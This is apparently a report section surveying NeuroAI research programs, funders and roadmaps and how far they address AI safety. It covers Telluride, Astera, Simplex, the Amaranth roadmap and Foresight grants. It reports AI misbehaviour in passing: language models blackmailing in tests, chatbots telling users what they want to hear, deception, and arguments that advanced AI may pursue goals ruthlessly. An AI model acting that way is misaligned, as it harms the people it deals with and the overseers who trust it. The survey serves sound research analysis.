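The Telluride workshop is much older than the word NeuroAI. In 1993, Terrence Sejnowski, Rodney Douglas and Christof Koch used a small NSF grant to hold a two-day meeting at a mountain condominium in California for people building brain-like circuits. The workshop moved to Telluride, Colorado, the next year and has returned there ever since. Kwabena Boahen, who spoke about the energy use of chips at the 2024 NIH workshop, appears in the 1994 group photographs in the Telluride Neuromorphic Workshop's *History of Workshop*.

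The Telluride workshop lasts three weeks, and participants spend most afternoons and evenings building things. About 30 students and postdocs and a couple of dozen faculty attended in 2025, according to *Call for Telluride Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering Workshop* (Slaney, 2025). Malcolm Slaney, who helps run the group on hearing, required every project to include people from at least two institutions. His group piloted a method that uses EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, to identify which sound a person is attending to.

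The 2026 Telluride workshop covered intention, robots and chips, and how activity in neural networks changes over space and time. Participants paid $2,000 toward lodging and facilities and covered their own travel, according to Johns Hopkins University's *2026 Telluride Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering Workshop* (2026). NSF has supported the workshop for more than 25 years. NSF's *Telluride Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering Workshop* (2023) cites the collaborations that begin there and the training of future leaders in universities and industry as reasons for this support.

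Sejnowski led three days of NeuroAI discussions at Telluride in July 2026. The five subjects listed in *NeuroAI discussion group* are the same as those of the five groups at NSF's 2025 agenda-setting workshop. There was no session on safety. Carmen Amo Alonso, the NSF workshop's keynote speaker, introduced the session on robotics.

Neuromatch Academy teaches online, so it trains far more people than in-person schools, at far lower cost per student. According to Neuromatch's *Our Story*, the organizers of several summer schools started it together when the pandemic closed their classrooms. Students work through programming exercises in small groups with a teaching assistant. In 2024 Neuromatch added a two-week NeuroAI course on how brains and artificial networks learn, generalize and can be compared. An online course can reach students whose universities have no NeuroAI researchers, but it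 can't give them three weeks of in-person work with a robot. Telluride has also moved partly online, and says its reach grew from about 100 people a year to about 1,000 after it went online in 2020.

### What two programs contained

Two recent programs are complete enough to sort by subject: the 19 AAAI workshop papers listed in PMLR's *Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* (2026), and the 18 talks at Frontiers in NeuroAI. The table counts each paper or talk once, by its main aim, judged from its title and, for the Frontiers talks, the Kempner Institute's one-sentence summary.

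| Subject | Rule | AAAI workshop, 2026 | Frontiers in NeuroAI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI for neuroscience | Uses AI or computational models to explain brains or analyze brain data, or compares a model with a brain | 9 | 10 |
| Neuroscience for AI | Uses findings or recordings from brains to build, improve or test AI | 9 | 2 |
| Hardware | About neuromorphic systems | 1 | 0 |
| Technical AI safety | About making AI behave as intended or keeping it correctable | 0 | 0 |
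| AI alone | About AI, with no clear link to brains | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 19 | 18 |

Half of the AAAI papers apply AI to brain data, to diagnose patients from fMRI or decode brain signals. The other half apply ideas from neuroscience to AI. They present transformers (the networks behind language models) with brain-like prediction or spikes, and a method for handling tables of data that its authors compare to neural rewiring. The Frontiers talks leaned heavily toward explaining brains. Only two clearly used neuroscience to improve AI, one of them on networks that use traveling waves of activity to recognize shapes. A third of the talks were about AI alone, which fits the institute's practice of hiring AI researchers.

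Many of these choices are debatable. A paper that compares attention in an AI vision model with attention in the visual cortex could inform either field. The one hardware paper is counted as such because its title includes the word "neuromorphic", not because it names a chip, and another paper on spiking networks could have been counted with it. Konrad Kording's Frontiers talk on why most claims about causes are "bogus" barely fits any row, and is listed under AI for neuroscience because the institute put it there. The hardware count is also low because of the choice of meetings, since hardware researchers have their own meeting, Telluride.

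The zeros for safety are less striking than they look. In the LessWrong count of machine learning papers, 8.3% were about safety in 2026. If each AAAI paper had that chance of being about safety, the chance of a program with none would be

(1 − 0.083)¹⁹ ≈ 0.19,

or about one in five. The LessWrong count also included interpretability, which this table puts under AI alone. Two of the Frontiers talks were clearly about interpretability. One presented Patchscopes, a framework for interpreting language models, and in the other Fernanda Viégas described the guesses that chatbots make internally about their users. Such guesses matter for safety because a model could use them to tell people what they want to hear. A talk by Ellie Pavlick on how language models come to combine concepts might make a third. At 8.3%, one would expect about three safety items among the 37, so the two programs together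 were close to average by the broad definition and had nothing by the narrow one.

A paper's motive is also not always clear from its title. Steven Basart, who has worked on AI safety elsewhere, co-wrote *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, one of the AAAI papers. Another paper uses fMRI to expose shortcuts in image networks, a real weakness in which a network gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In the LessWrong count, that sort of problem falls under general reliability.

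Cosyne, a meeting mainly about brains, lists 20 workshops for 2026. Their titles are only a rough guide to content, but none mentions AI safety. One workshop was about interpretability in brains and machines, and another was about brain-inspired AI. In an undated Cosyne notice, the organizers of a workshop on brain-inspired AI said they wanted more efficient and capable systems and thought the gains of large language models had begun to level off. Those gains have not leveled off. The organizers also mentioned hallucinations, but as a flaw that better designs would fix.

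### A keynote on alignment

The most prominent discussion of AI safety at any of these meetings was a keynote at Cosyne 2026 by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and pioneer of interpretability. He spoke by video and asked the organizers not to post the recording, so the account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* may be the fullest public one. It is one person's impression, based partly on notes taken in the dark.

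Olah said he would not give a standard talk because the moment was too important. He said he was worried about misaligned AI causing disasters, AI weapons, authoritarian governments using AI, harm to mental health, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He told the audience they had "two to three years" to make a difference.

He then described how researchers find patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to concepts, including emotions such as anger and calm, and strengthen or weaken them. Changing the emotional patterns changes what the model does, including how often it uses blackmail in tests. Olah wanted neuroscientists to help with this work, and gave two reasons. Brains and language models are both networks in which single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so similar methods may work on both. Language models are also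 much easier to study than brains, so scientists who can't understand a model have little hope of understanding a brain. A researcher can see every connection in a model, freeze it and repeat an experiment as often as necessary.

The blogger agreed with both points but thought the talk went badly. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted jokes about the talk in the conference chat. The blogger thinks this happened because scientists who care about intelligence of any kind have mostly left for AI, where there is more money, and those who remain want to understand animals. The survey of NeuroAI trainees by Luppi and colleagues fits this explanation, since only one small group of respondents leaned toward using neuroscience to improve AI.

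Some neuroscientists are interested in the research Olah described. Later that week, Ciana Deveau and Jake Russin ran the Cosyne workshop on interpretability in brains and machines. It is easier to interest this audience in methods that work on both than in a change of career, so a safety funder who wanted neuroscientists' help could start by paying for work on such methods.

Meetings devoted to neuroscience and AI safety are very rare. There seems to be no regular conference, though the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, held a workshop in 2024. In November 2024, Patrick Mineault gave an eight-minute talk in Bangkok with the same title as the research agenda he wrote with colleagues, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, but it was part of a much larger event on other subjects.

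Other programs use terms from AI safety for different subjects. The Re-Align workshop, which held its third edition in April 2026, is about representational alignment, according to ICLR. The British Neuroscience Association held a sold-out day in London in May 2026. The association's *AI and the Brain 2026* (2026) lists AI safety among the subjects, but none of the talks it describes was about controlling AI. The closest was a session on trust, privacy, security and safety in brain-related technology, which belongs mostly to neuroethics.

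## The Astera Institute's brain-inspired AGI program

The Astera Institute is a nonprofit funder in Emeryville, California, that names safe AI among its aims. Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune from the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, founded it in 2020 with the biologist Seemay Chou. McCaleb wants Astera to work out how brains produce intelligence and then build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same principles. Doris Tsao, who helped organize both the 2024 NAISys meeting and the NIH workshop, has since left the University of California, Berkeley, for Astera.

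### Two pledges

In December 2025, Astera (2025) announced that Tsao would lead a neuroscience program with more than $600 million in funding over ten years. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, published two months later, McCaleb (2026) committed more than $1 billion to AGI research over the coming decade. George, who leads that research, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded the brain-inspired AI companies Numenta and Vicarious.

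McCaleb's announcement doesn't make clear whether the billion includes Tsao's $600 million, since it describes neuroscience and AI as two programs "in tight integration". A Forbes article that interviewed both men, available as QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), describes the neuroscience money as "on top of" the billion. The total is probably at least $1.6 billion, or about $160 million a year if Astera spends it evenly. That is nearly five times the Kempner Institute's income and more than a third of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget. If the sums do overlap, Astera would still have about three times as much per year as the Kempner.

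McCaleb made these promises to an institute he runs, so nobody outside it could hold him to them, but he can probably afford to keep them. Astera's *Research Scientist* job advertisement mentions an endowment of more than $3 billion, and $160 million is about 5% of that. Forbes estimated McCaleb's own fortune at $3.9 billion, although much of it came from cryptocurrency and could shrink.

The AGI budget is modest for the AI industry. Yann LeCun's new company, AMI, raised $1 billion in its first funding round to build world models, which Astera also wants to build. That investment makes McCaleb's claim that commercial money is concentrated on transformers seem a little overstated.

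### A laboratory run like a start-up

Astera does this research in-house. *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) describes technical divisions whose leaders have "CEO-like authority", and a separate foundation that handles administration. Besides giving grants, the divisions can hire people, sign contracts, hold competitions or invest in companies. George told Forbes that philanthropy suits the work because start-ups have to worry about the next demonstration to attract investors. Under this arrangement, George and Tsao also don't have to persuade outside reviewers, who might have caught a weak idea early.

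Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* lists 13 members of the neuroscience division, including McCaleb, and three outside scientists as of November 2026. Only five of the 13, counting Tsao, hold posts as scientists. The others include a probe engineer, an animal trainer and operations staff. George hoped to have 30 AI researchers by the end of the year, but the number he hired doesn't appear to be public.

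Astera also supports outsiders through a residency of 12 to 18 months. Residents receive $125,000 to $250,000 a year and a project budget of up to $1.5 million, so a single residency could cost almost $1.9 million. By comparison, the Simons Foundation's Physics of Learning collaboration has about $118,000 a year for each investigator. Astera is also offering recent graduates research posts at $75,000 a year, starting in June 2027.

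### Writing to the brain

Tsao is known for working out how the primate brain represents faces and objects. Her program at Astera rests on a hypothesis that the brain's internal model of the world is compositional, meaning that it combines a limited set of elements by rules, as a language combines words. One such rule might separate what an object is from where it is. If the rule were simple addition, researchers could predict the activity for a combination they had never recorded:

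r(apple, left) = r(apple, right) − r(cup, right) + r(cup, left),

where each r is the pattern of activity across many neurons when an animal sees that object in that place. The real rule is unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows how the test would work. Researchers would record many patterns, guess the rule, compute a new pattern and stimulate the neurons to produce it. If the animal then behaved as though it saw an apple on the left, the rule would have passed a much harder test than predicting recordings.

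The first experiments are on mice. In March 2026, according to Forbes, Astera's scientists were planning to implant small devices that record a mouse's neurons while it runs a maze, and to build a library of which patterns of neural activity go with which perceptions and actions. In late April, they were still recruiting someone to help set up the animal colony and perform the surgery, according to the job advertisement *Senior Research Associate, Rodent Neuroscience* (2026). Wim Vanduffel, who joined from KU Leuven, is leading work on an atlas of the macaque brain. Astera plans to move on to people eventually.

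No experimental results from Tsao's team seem to be public yet. In November the division's news consisted of three announcements and an essay. A year is short for a program that has to build its own probes and train its own animals, so the lack of public results is weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is right.

Astera's stated goal has become more ambitious since the 2025 announcement, which was about perception, cognition and conscious experience. Astera's *Neuro* now gives the ultimate mission as taking consciousness "from evolved to engineered" and raises the possibility of extending or merging minds. Writing thoughts into human brains would be a central problem for neuroethics, but Astera's descriptions of the program discuss its medical benefits and not consent or misuse.

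### Agents that learn from rare rewards

George's division wants to build agents that keep learning, remember usefully and plan. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists the problems the division is working on, including credit assignment when rewards are sparse, as when an agent gets a single reward after a thousand actions. Another is learning a world model with several levels, in which lower levels track details, such as the position of a hand, and higher levels track things that change more slowly, such as whether the agent is cooking or cleaning.

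The levels matter because planning one small action at a time quickly becomes impossible. An agent with b possible moves at each step and d steps to plan faces bᵈ sequences. If it can first divide the task into k subgoals of equal length, it has to search only

k × b^(d/k)

sequences. With four possible moves and 20 steps, that is about a trillion sequences without subgoals and 4,096 with four of them. The hard part is finding good subgoals, which people seem to do without much effort, and George's team hopes that the structure of the neocortex will suggest how.

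George's earlier work gives some reason to take this seriously. At Vicarious, his team broke text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out programs, with far less training data than usual. As far as public sources show, the new division hasn't published a comparable result. Astera tells its researchers they needn't publish, so the lack of publications could mean either that they have little to report or that they are in no hurry to report it.

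### Claims that aged quickly

In February 2026 McCaleb wrote that AI systems couldn't keep to coherent goals over long, complex sequences of actions, couldn't learn continuously as people do, needed massive datasets where people need a few examples, and failed to generalize to unfamiliar situations. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is unrelated to the institute. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, infers the goal and plans how to reach it. The model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, where it also used fewer actions than the median human.

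These results make the claims about planning and generalization largely outdated, at least for tasks on a screen. The claim about data also has to be narrower, because although training the model took an enormous amount of text, the trained model could work out a new environment faster than most people.

McCaleb's criticism holds up best on continual learning. The model can keep notes on its reasoning during a task, but its connections stay fixed while it plays, so the notes don't lastingly change what it knows. Still, the difference between the two scores suggests that much of what looked like a lack of ability was a lack of memory, which OpenAI's engineers supplied without copying the hippocampus. Handling physical objects also remains hard, as Zador and colleagues point out in their 2026 roadmap.

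This is awkward for Astera because its AI division measures progress with tasks at which people do much better than the best AI, and there are fewer and fewer such tasks. If none are left by the time George's agents are competitive, the remaining arguments for the program will be efficiency and safety.

### The case that brain-like AI would be safer

McCaleb's argument for safety has four steps:

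1. Nobody knows how to keep the goals of current AI systems in line with human values in situations they weren't trained for, or how to explain their decisions reliably.
2. Brains use computational principles that current architectures lack.
3. People would find it easier to understand AI built on those principles.
4. Such AI would be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

He is right about the unsolved problems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published just after the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that AI companies still don't know exactly how their models think. But this doesn't show that the transformer is to blame. If a reward captures only part of what people want, a system that learns from it may go wrong whatever its architecture. Goals should also be harder to keep stable in a system that never stops learning, which is the kind Astera wants to build.

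Brains probably also work differently from current AI systems in some important ways, given how little energy and data they need. Astera concedes that nobody yet understands how brains manage with so little. The principles that make a brain efficient may also be unrelated to whether it is safe.

McCaleb told Forbes that a system that works more like a human brain would be less of an "abstract mathematical thing that ends up being very alien." But people's familiarity with one another doesn't extend to how their brains work. They predict each other well because they share needs and experiences, and neuroscientists still can't read a person's intentions from their neurons. As Chris Olah told the audience at Cosyne, language models are much easier to study than brains. A brain-inspired AI would also be software, so researchers could inspect it just as thoroughly, but being software gives it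 no advantage over a transformer.

Tsao's hypothesis offers a better reason for optimism, because if an AI system built its thoughts from distinct symbols for objects and relations, a researcher might be able to tell from those symbols what it was thinking about. For this to work, the hypothesis must be true, George's team must be able to build it into a machine, and the machine's symbols must still match human concepts after it has learned things no human knows.

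The claim about natural alignment blurs two meanings of "alignment": representing the world as people do and wanting what people want. A system could have the first without the second, just as a burglar may see a house exactly as its owner does but want something different from it. The 2023 experiment provides some evidence for a link, since agents with more human-like representations learned human values faster. But the researchers were teaching the agents those values, so human-like perception may make values easier to learn without removing the need to teach them.

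Astera's *AI Safety* is more careful, saying only that some paths to advanced AI are probably safer than others, and that it would be useful to discover whether a brain-like approach is "significantly more or less risky". Astera could investigate this sensible question by giving a brain-inspired agent and a conventional one the same training, then measuring how often each pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. There is no sign of such an experiment so far.

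### Byrnes's objection

The most developed objection comes from Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who trained as a physicist and works on AI safety in Boston. In *My AGI safety research—2025 review, '26 plans*, Byrnes (2025) thanks McCaleb and the institute for supporting his research since August 2022. His profile still listed the fellowship in September 2026.

Like George and McCaleb, Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than a language model, and that somebody will eventually reproduce it. But he draws the opposite conclusion about safety. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarizes his picture of the brain as two systems. A learning subsystem picks up nearly everything from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards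 that determine what the first one learns.

The distinction is easy to see in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that maximize

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over what might happen. A better learning algorithm makes the agent better at getting a high V, but the programmers still have to decide what counts as a reward. Two agents with the same brain-like algorithm and world model could pursue completely different goals.

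In people, part of the reward is social. Byrnes describes one example, which he calls "Approval Reward", in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. When two people are paying attention to each other and one seems to feel good, the other feels good too, and so wants to be liked. An engineer who copied the cortex perfectly but left out this reward would get an agent that understood what people feel but had no reason to care unless caring was useful. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published a week before McCaleb announced George's appointment, Byrnes (2026) argued that superintelligent AI will be like this unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

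The objection applies quite directly to Astera's plans. George's division is studying the neocortex, and Astera is advertising for people to build agents based on reinforcement learning, in a job posting titled *Research Scientist Hierarchical RL Agents*. In a July 2026 post, Byrnes called reinforcement learning combined with search "a terrifying way to build AGI".

One reply is that Astera could copy the social drives as well. Byrnes himself is trying to work out how. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGI probably is too. Some people turn out wise and kind, so at least one known design sometimes works. Tsao's program could contribute, because it includes the question of how the self acquires motivations. McCaleb also counts motivation among the things transformers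 lack, but he mentions it as a missing ability. The published plans concentrate on objects, concepts and planning, and don't cover compassion or the wish for approval.

Byrnes is not confident that copying the drives would be enough. He worries most that human social instincts may work well only in a creature that thinks at human speed, lives among people and can't overpower them. An AGI might satisfy none of these conditions, and even a person with decent instincts could be dangerous with absolute power.

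Another reply is that AI doesn't need human-like motives to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. If this is right, leaving out human social drives would be less disastrous than Byrnes fears, because engineers could train in other motives that keep the AI safe. But there would also be much less reason to think that a brain-inspired system would be safer.

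Both sides of this dispute assume that brain-like algorithms will matter. In December 2025 Byrnes guessed that language models would plateau before reaching AGI, though he admitted that they hadn't yet, and they still haven't. If conventional systems reach AGI first, Astera's program and the danger he sees in it will both matter less. His argument that human-like thinking doesn't imply human values would apply in either case, and neither reply answers it convincingly.

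### Publishing everything

Astera promises to share Tsao's results, data, code and methods as they come, outside traditional journals, which it considers slow. McCaleb extends this commitment to AGI, arguing that spreading the work across the field is better than "locking insights away". Under the institute's safety policy, however, Astera assesses possible harms and weighs the consequences before releasing code or publishing results.

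Openness has advantages for safety. Outside researchers could look for flaws in a new kind of AI while it was still weak, and no single company would control it. As a nonprofit with an endowment, Astera is also under less pressure to become secretive than OpenAI was.

The risk grows with the program's success. If George's team found a learning algorithm much more efficient than today's, publishing it would irreversibly make it available to companies with far more computing power and to people with no interest in safety. Astera hasn't published criteria for what it would withhold or said who would decide. Such criteria hardly matter for recordings of mice in mazes, but they would be easier to agree on before such an algorithm exists.

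### The safety work Astera pays for

Astera's *Neuro & AGI* lists safety as one of three efforts, alongside neuroscience and AI, and warns that AI could "destroy what humans care about". The institute does not state a budget for safety, but it funds people who work on it, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a mission statement. Byrnes is one of them, and the largest safety effort is a research group called Simplex.

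Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded Simplex in 2024. Mahalingam calls it an Astera grantee in *Understanding intelligence* (2025), and by March 2026 it was hiring at Astera's headquarters. The group states its view that "understanding is safety" in its job advertisement, *Senior Research Scientist* (Simplex, 2026).

Its best-known result concerns what a transformer learns when it is trained to predict the next word or symbol. Suppose a hidden process with three possible states produces the symbols. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after each symbol, using the same kind of rule that Xaq Pitkow uses to describe animals. Because the three probabilities add up to one, each possible set of them is a point in a triangle. Shai, Riechers and their colleagues found the same geometry in the transformer's internal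 activity, so the network keeps track of the hidden states even though it is trained only to predict symbols. Simplex has presented this work at NeurIPS and a follow-up at ICML.

This is interpretability research with an explicit safety motive, which most of the Kempner Institute's interpretability papers lack. It would not yet clearly pass the test of predicting, detecting or correcting a failure that matters, because the theory is best established on small artificial processes. Simplex is now trying to apply it to frontier models.

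Its main subject so far has been the transformer, the architecture that George's division hopes to improve on. The work may well make current AI safer, but it provides no evidence that brain-inspired AI would be safer. Byrnes's research addresses brain-like AGI, and he wants to produce reward functions that the builders of such systems could use. There is no public sign that George's team has adopted any of his proposals or tested them on its agents.

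## Amaranth, Foresight and other funders that named AI safety

Astera argues only briefly and in general terms that brain-like AI would be safer. The Amaranth Foundation, a much smaller funder, has released a detailed argument of more than a hundred pages. James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, founded Amaranth to fund research on aging and the brain. According to its *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, Amaranth has given or committed over $50 million in the past few years. That total covers NeuroAI, brain aging, the genetics of centenarians and new neurotechnology, so it doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

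Patrick Mineault, then at Amaranth, led the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which came out in November 2024. His co-authors came from universities, the Allen Institute and several smaller research organizations. The first version had 14 authors and assessed seven ways that neuroscience could make AI safer. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor later joined them and added a section on an eighth.

### Eight paths to safer AI

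Mineault and colleagues use a framework that DeepMind introduced in 2018, which divides technical AI safety into three problems. Robustness means coping with inputs the makers did not expect. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they say. Assurance means being able to check that the system works as intended.

The Transmitter article *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* illustrates robustness with a photo of a dog called Marvin. An AI model correctly labels the photo as a chihuahua, but after noise too faint for people to see is added, it confidently labels the photo as a microwave. Images altered to fool a model like this are called adversarial examples, and people mostly aren't fooled by them.

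| Path | Safety problem | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model the senses and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness | Few recordings of how brains respond to adversarial images |
| Build a digital twin of a whole animal or person, with a virtual body | Simulation | Little data on whole brains during natural behavior |
| Simulate a brain in detail from its wiring | Simulation | The cost of mapping, and unknown rules of learning |
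| Build AI from separate modules based on theories of human thought | Simulation, assurance | Needs new datasets, models and programming languages |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Noisy data, and behavior is cheaper to record |
| Train AI through stages that follow evolution | Specification | Nobody has built the sequence of tasks |
| Infer the brain's goals and rewards | Specification | Different goals explain the same recordings equally well |
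| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance | AI researchers may already have adopted the best ones |

"Simulation" here means copying a mind as a whole, in the hope that its safe habits come with it. Mineault and colleagues recognize that not all human habits are safe, so they want to copy selected properties, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, and leave out others, such as aggression. This is harder if researchers copy everything because they don't understand which part of the brain does what.

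### Copying how animals see

The most developed path begins with a digital twin of an animal's visual system, like those that co-author Andreas Tolias builds for mice. The twin is a network with a shared "core", which extracts features from the image, and a separate "readout" for each neuron, which weights those features to predict the neuron's response. Once the twin predicts responses well, researchers can study how it stays reliable or train an AI system to imitate its internal activity.

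Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies to estimate how much recording a good twin needs. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time:

accuracy = σ(a log t + c).

Here accuracy is the share of a neuron's predictable variation that the twin captures, t is the recording time, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and a and c are fitted to the data. To reach 80% accuracy, a twin would need about 3 hours of recording in the first visual area of a macaque, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse, and 26 hours in V4, a later area of the macaque's visual system. A single session with current probes lasts 3 or 4 hours at most, so recording enough data from V4 would take several days.

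Sharing data between animals can greatly reduce the recording needed from a new one. A core trained on eight mice needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. The estimates are a best case because most of the studies tested their models on images similar to the training images.

It is much less certain that a twin would make AI more robust. Several teams have added recordings from mice or monkeys to the training of image networks, and accuracy on noisy or adversarial images rose by 9 to 37 percentage points. But they mostly compared these networks with ordinary ones, which have no defenses. The standard defense is adversarial training, which means training a network directly on adversarial examples.

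Mineault and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a simulation, using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. They trained student networks to copy either its answers alone or both its answers and its internal activity, then attacked them. With the least training data, students that copied only the answers reached 45% accuracy, those that also copied the activity reached 62%, and those given adversarial training reached 68%. Combining adversarial training with copying the activity added at most one percentage point, which engineers could probably get by doubling the computing power. In a second simulation, the benefit of copying disappeared when the activity was noisy, as recordings from real neurons are.

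They conclude that brain data offers a rather narrow direct route to better robustness, and see more hope in discovering principles that could inspire new methods. This seems right. They estimate the hours of recording this path requires and not its dollar cost, but it is clearly one of the cheaper ones, at least in animals. A human version is more speculative because researchers seldom record from single neurons in people's visual cortex.

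### Simulating a brain from its wiring

The most ambitious path is to map every connection in a human brain and run the result on a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this might be a safer route to AGI because people would understand a simulated human better than an alien machine, the simulation would have human values, and the huge effort required would give people warning. Mineault and colleagues find a weakness in each argument. A simulation might think far faster than people do, human values include the pursuit of power, and an early, crude simulation might speed up work on the next one.

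To make the map, researchers slice and image the brain and have software trace the wiring, as the MICrONS teams did. People then correct the software's mistakes. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning, so researchers have to measure these in other tissue and infer the rest.

The best evidence comes from a simulation of the whole fly brain, in which very simple neurons, connected according to the wiring map, reproduced known feeding and grooming behaviors. Nobody knows whether neurons that simple would be enough for a mind. Detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons take about 500 processor-hours to simulate one second. If processor time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of a human brain would take roughly a billion processor-hours.

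The main bottleneck is proofreading. Correcting the fly map took 33 person-years. An earlier roadmap estimated that correcting a mouse map would take 300,000 to 1 million person-years and more than 97% of the project's budget. Mineault and colleagues scale up that estimate by brain volume and get $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain.

They also describe a possible way to lower the cost. If researchers could give each neuron its own molecular barcode, visible as a combination of colors under a light microscope, software could follow the neuron without losing track of it. By one estimate, mapping a mouse brain this way would cost $7 million, after $10 million for equipment. Mineault and colleagues think a human map could then cost less than $1 billion and take less than ten years. That would be at least 20,000 times cheaper than the first estimate, but it depends on several techniques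 that nobody has yet combined at this scale. One co-author, Andrew Payne, works at E11 Bio, which builds brain-mapping tools, so the group is not entirely disinterested.

### What brain data adds to behavior

AI companies already train models on what people write, choose and approve of. Brain data could also show how people reach their decisions. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved at recognizing speech and sentence types. Another team fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. Mineault and colleagues found no clear demonstration that brain data helps with a safety problem.

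Asking people questions is also a faster way to get information than recording their brains. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, while in the studies that Mineault and colleagues compared, decoders using implanted electrodes reached about 13 and fMRI reached about 7. Each volunteer would probably have to spend tens or hundreds of hours in a scanner to overcome the noise. Collecting brain data therefore makes sense mainly for things people can't or won't report, such as snap judgments and hidden motives.

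A related problem with inferring the brain's goals is that a model's good match to brain activity doesn't reveal which goal the brain is pursuing. Language models trained to predict the next word and models trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain activity equally well. Mineault and colleagues include Steven Byrnes's proposal to copy human social drives in this approach. They call it a valuable synthesis but don't evaluate it separately.

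### Zador's plan to domesticate AI

In his section, Zador proposes training AI agents to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them. The agents would first learn to move, then to hunt and escape, and later to cooperate and use tools. Each generation would pass what it learned to the next through a compressed "genome", as in his laboratory's earlier work.

One aim is to prevent "alien errors", mistakes no animal would make. An image network may mistake a cow on sand for a camel because camels usually appear on sand. Animals evolved to pick out predators and prey against any background, so a system that first learned to do the same might not make this mistake.

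Another aim is to balance several goals at once. A thirsty zebra has to weigh its need for water against the risk of crocodiles. Engineers usually combine goals in a single formula,

L = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃,

where each L measures failure at one goal and each β is its weight. In practice, one goal often dominates the others. Zador thinks agents that had to survive in a varied world would learn a better balance, and that their social training would make them easier to domesticate, the idea he also put forward at the NSF workshop.

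The plan has no results yet. It also lists learning from less data and acting autonomously in unfamiliar places as benefits, both of which would make AI more capable. If the social stages worked less well than the hunting stages, the agent would be more autonomous but lack the instincts meant to make it safe.

### Foresight's grants

The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986, supports technologies that it considers too early or too interdisciplinary for established funders. It has funded neurotechnology as part of its AI safety grants since 2023. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* invites proposals in four areas:

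- "lo-fi" brain emulations, which imitate what a brain does without copying its wiring;
- AI models trained on brain data;
- brain-computer interfaces that help people work with AI or supervise it;
- AI designs based on biology, and neuroscience tools for interpretability.

Most grants range from $10,000 to just over $300,000. Staff review proposals every quarter and send the strong ones to technical advisers, aiming to decide within eight weeks. The page lists a yearly total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million, which seems to cover all of Foresight's AI safety grants, not only those for neurotechnology.

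In this call, the Foresight Institute explicitly asks for safety work, which most NeuroAI programs do not. But only one of the eight past projects it describes aims to change how an AI system behaves. That project tests "self-other overlap", the idea that a model will deceive people less if it represents itself and others in similar ways. Another reviews whether brain-computer interfaces could help people oversee AI in real time. The other six are on brain emulation, brain imaging or the modeling of animals. One of these is developing silicon nanoparticles that would let microscopes image deeper into living brains, and another simulates how a brain grows from a single cell. Most of this work would count as neuroscience under the Emerging Technology Observatory's rule.

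The program may also be shrinking. According to an undated notice on the grant page, it is changing focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. In 2026 fundsforNGOs listed a Foresight program with about $3 million a year and typical grants of $10,000 to $100,000. Its seven areas included neurotechnology, longevity and nanotechnology.

### The workshop in Berkeley

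In May 2024 Foresight gathered about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley, California, to discuss whole brain emulation and related routes to safe AI. The participants included Jed McCaleb of Astera and four of the people who published the Amaranth roadmap six months later. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) records the participants' rough estimates for four approaches.

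| Approach | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Lo-fi emulation | $20 million for a mouse, $1–2 billion for a human | 4 years for a mouse, 7 for a human |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| AI with prosocial traits | $1 million | 3 years |

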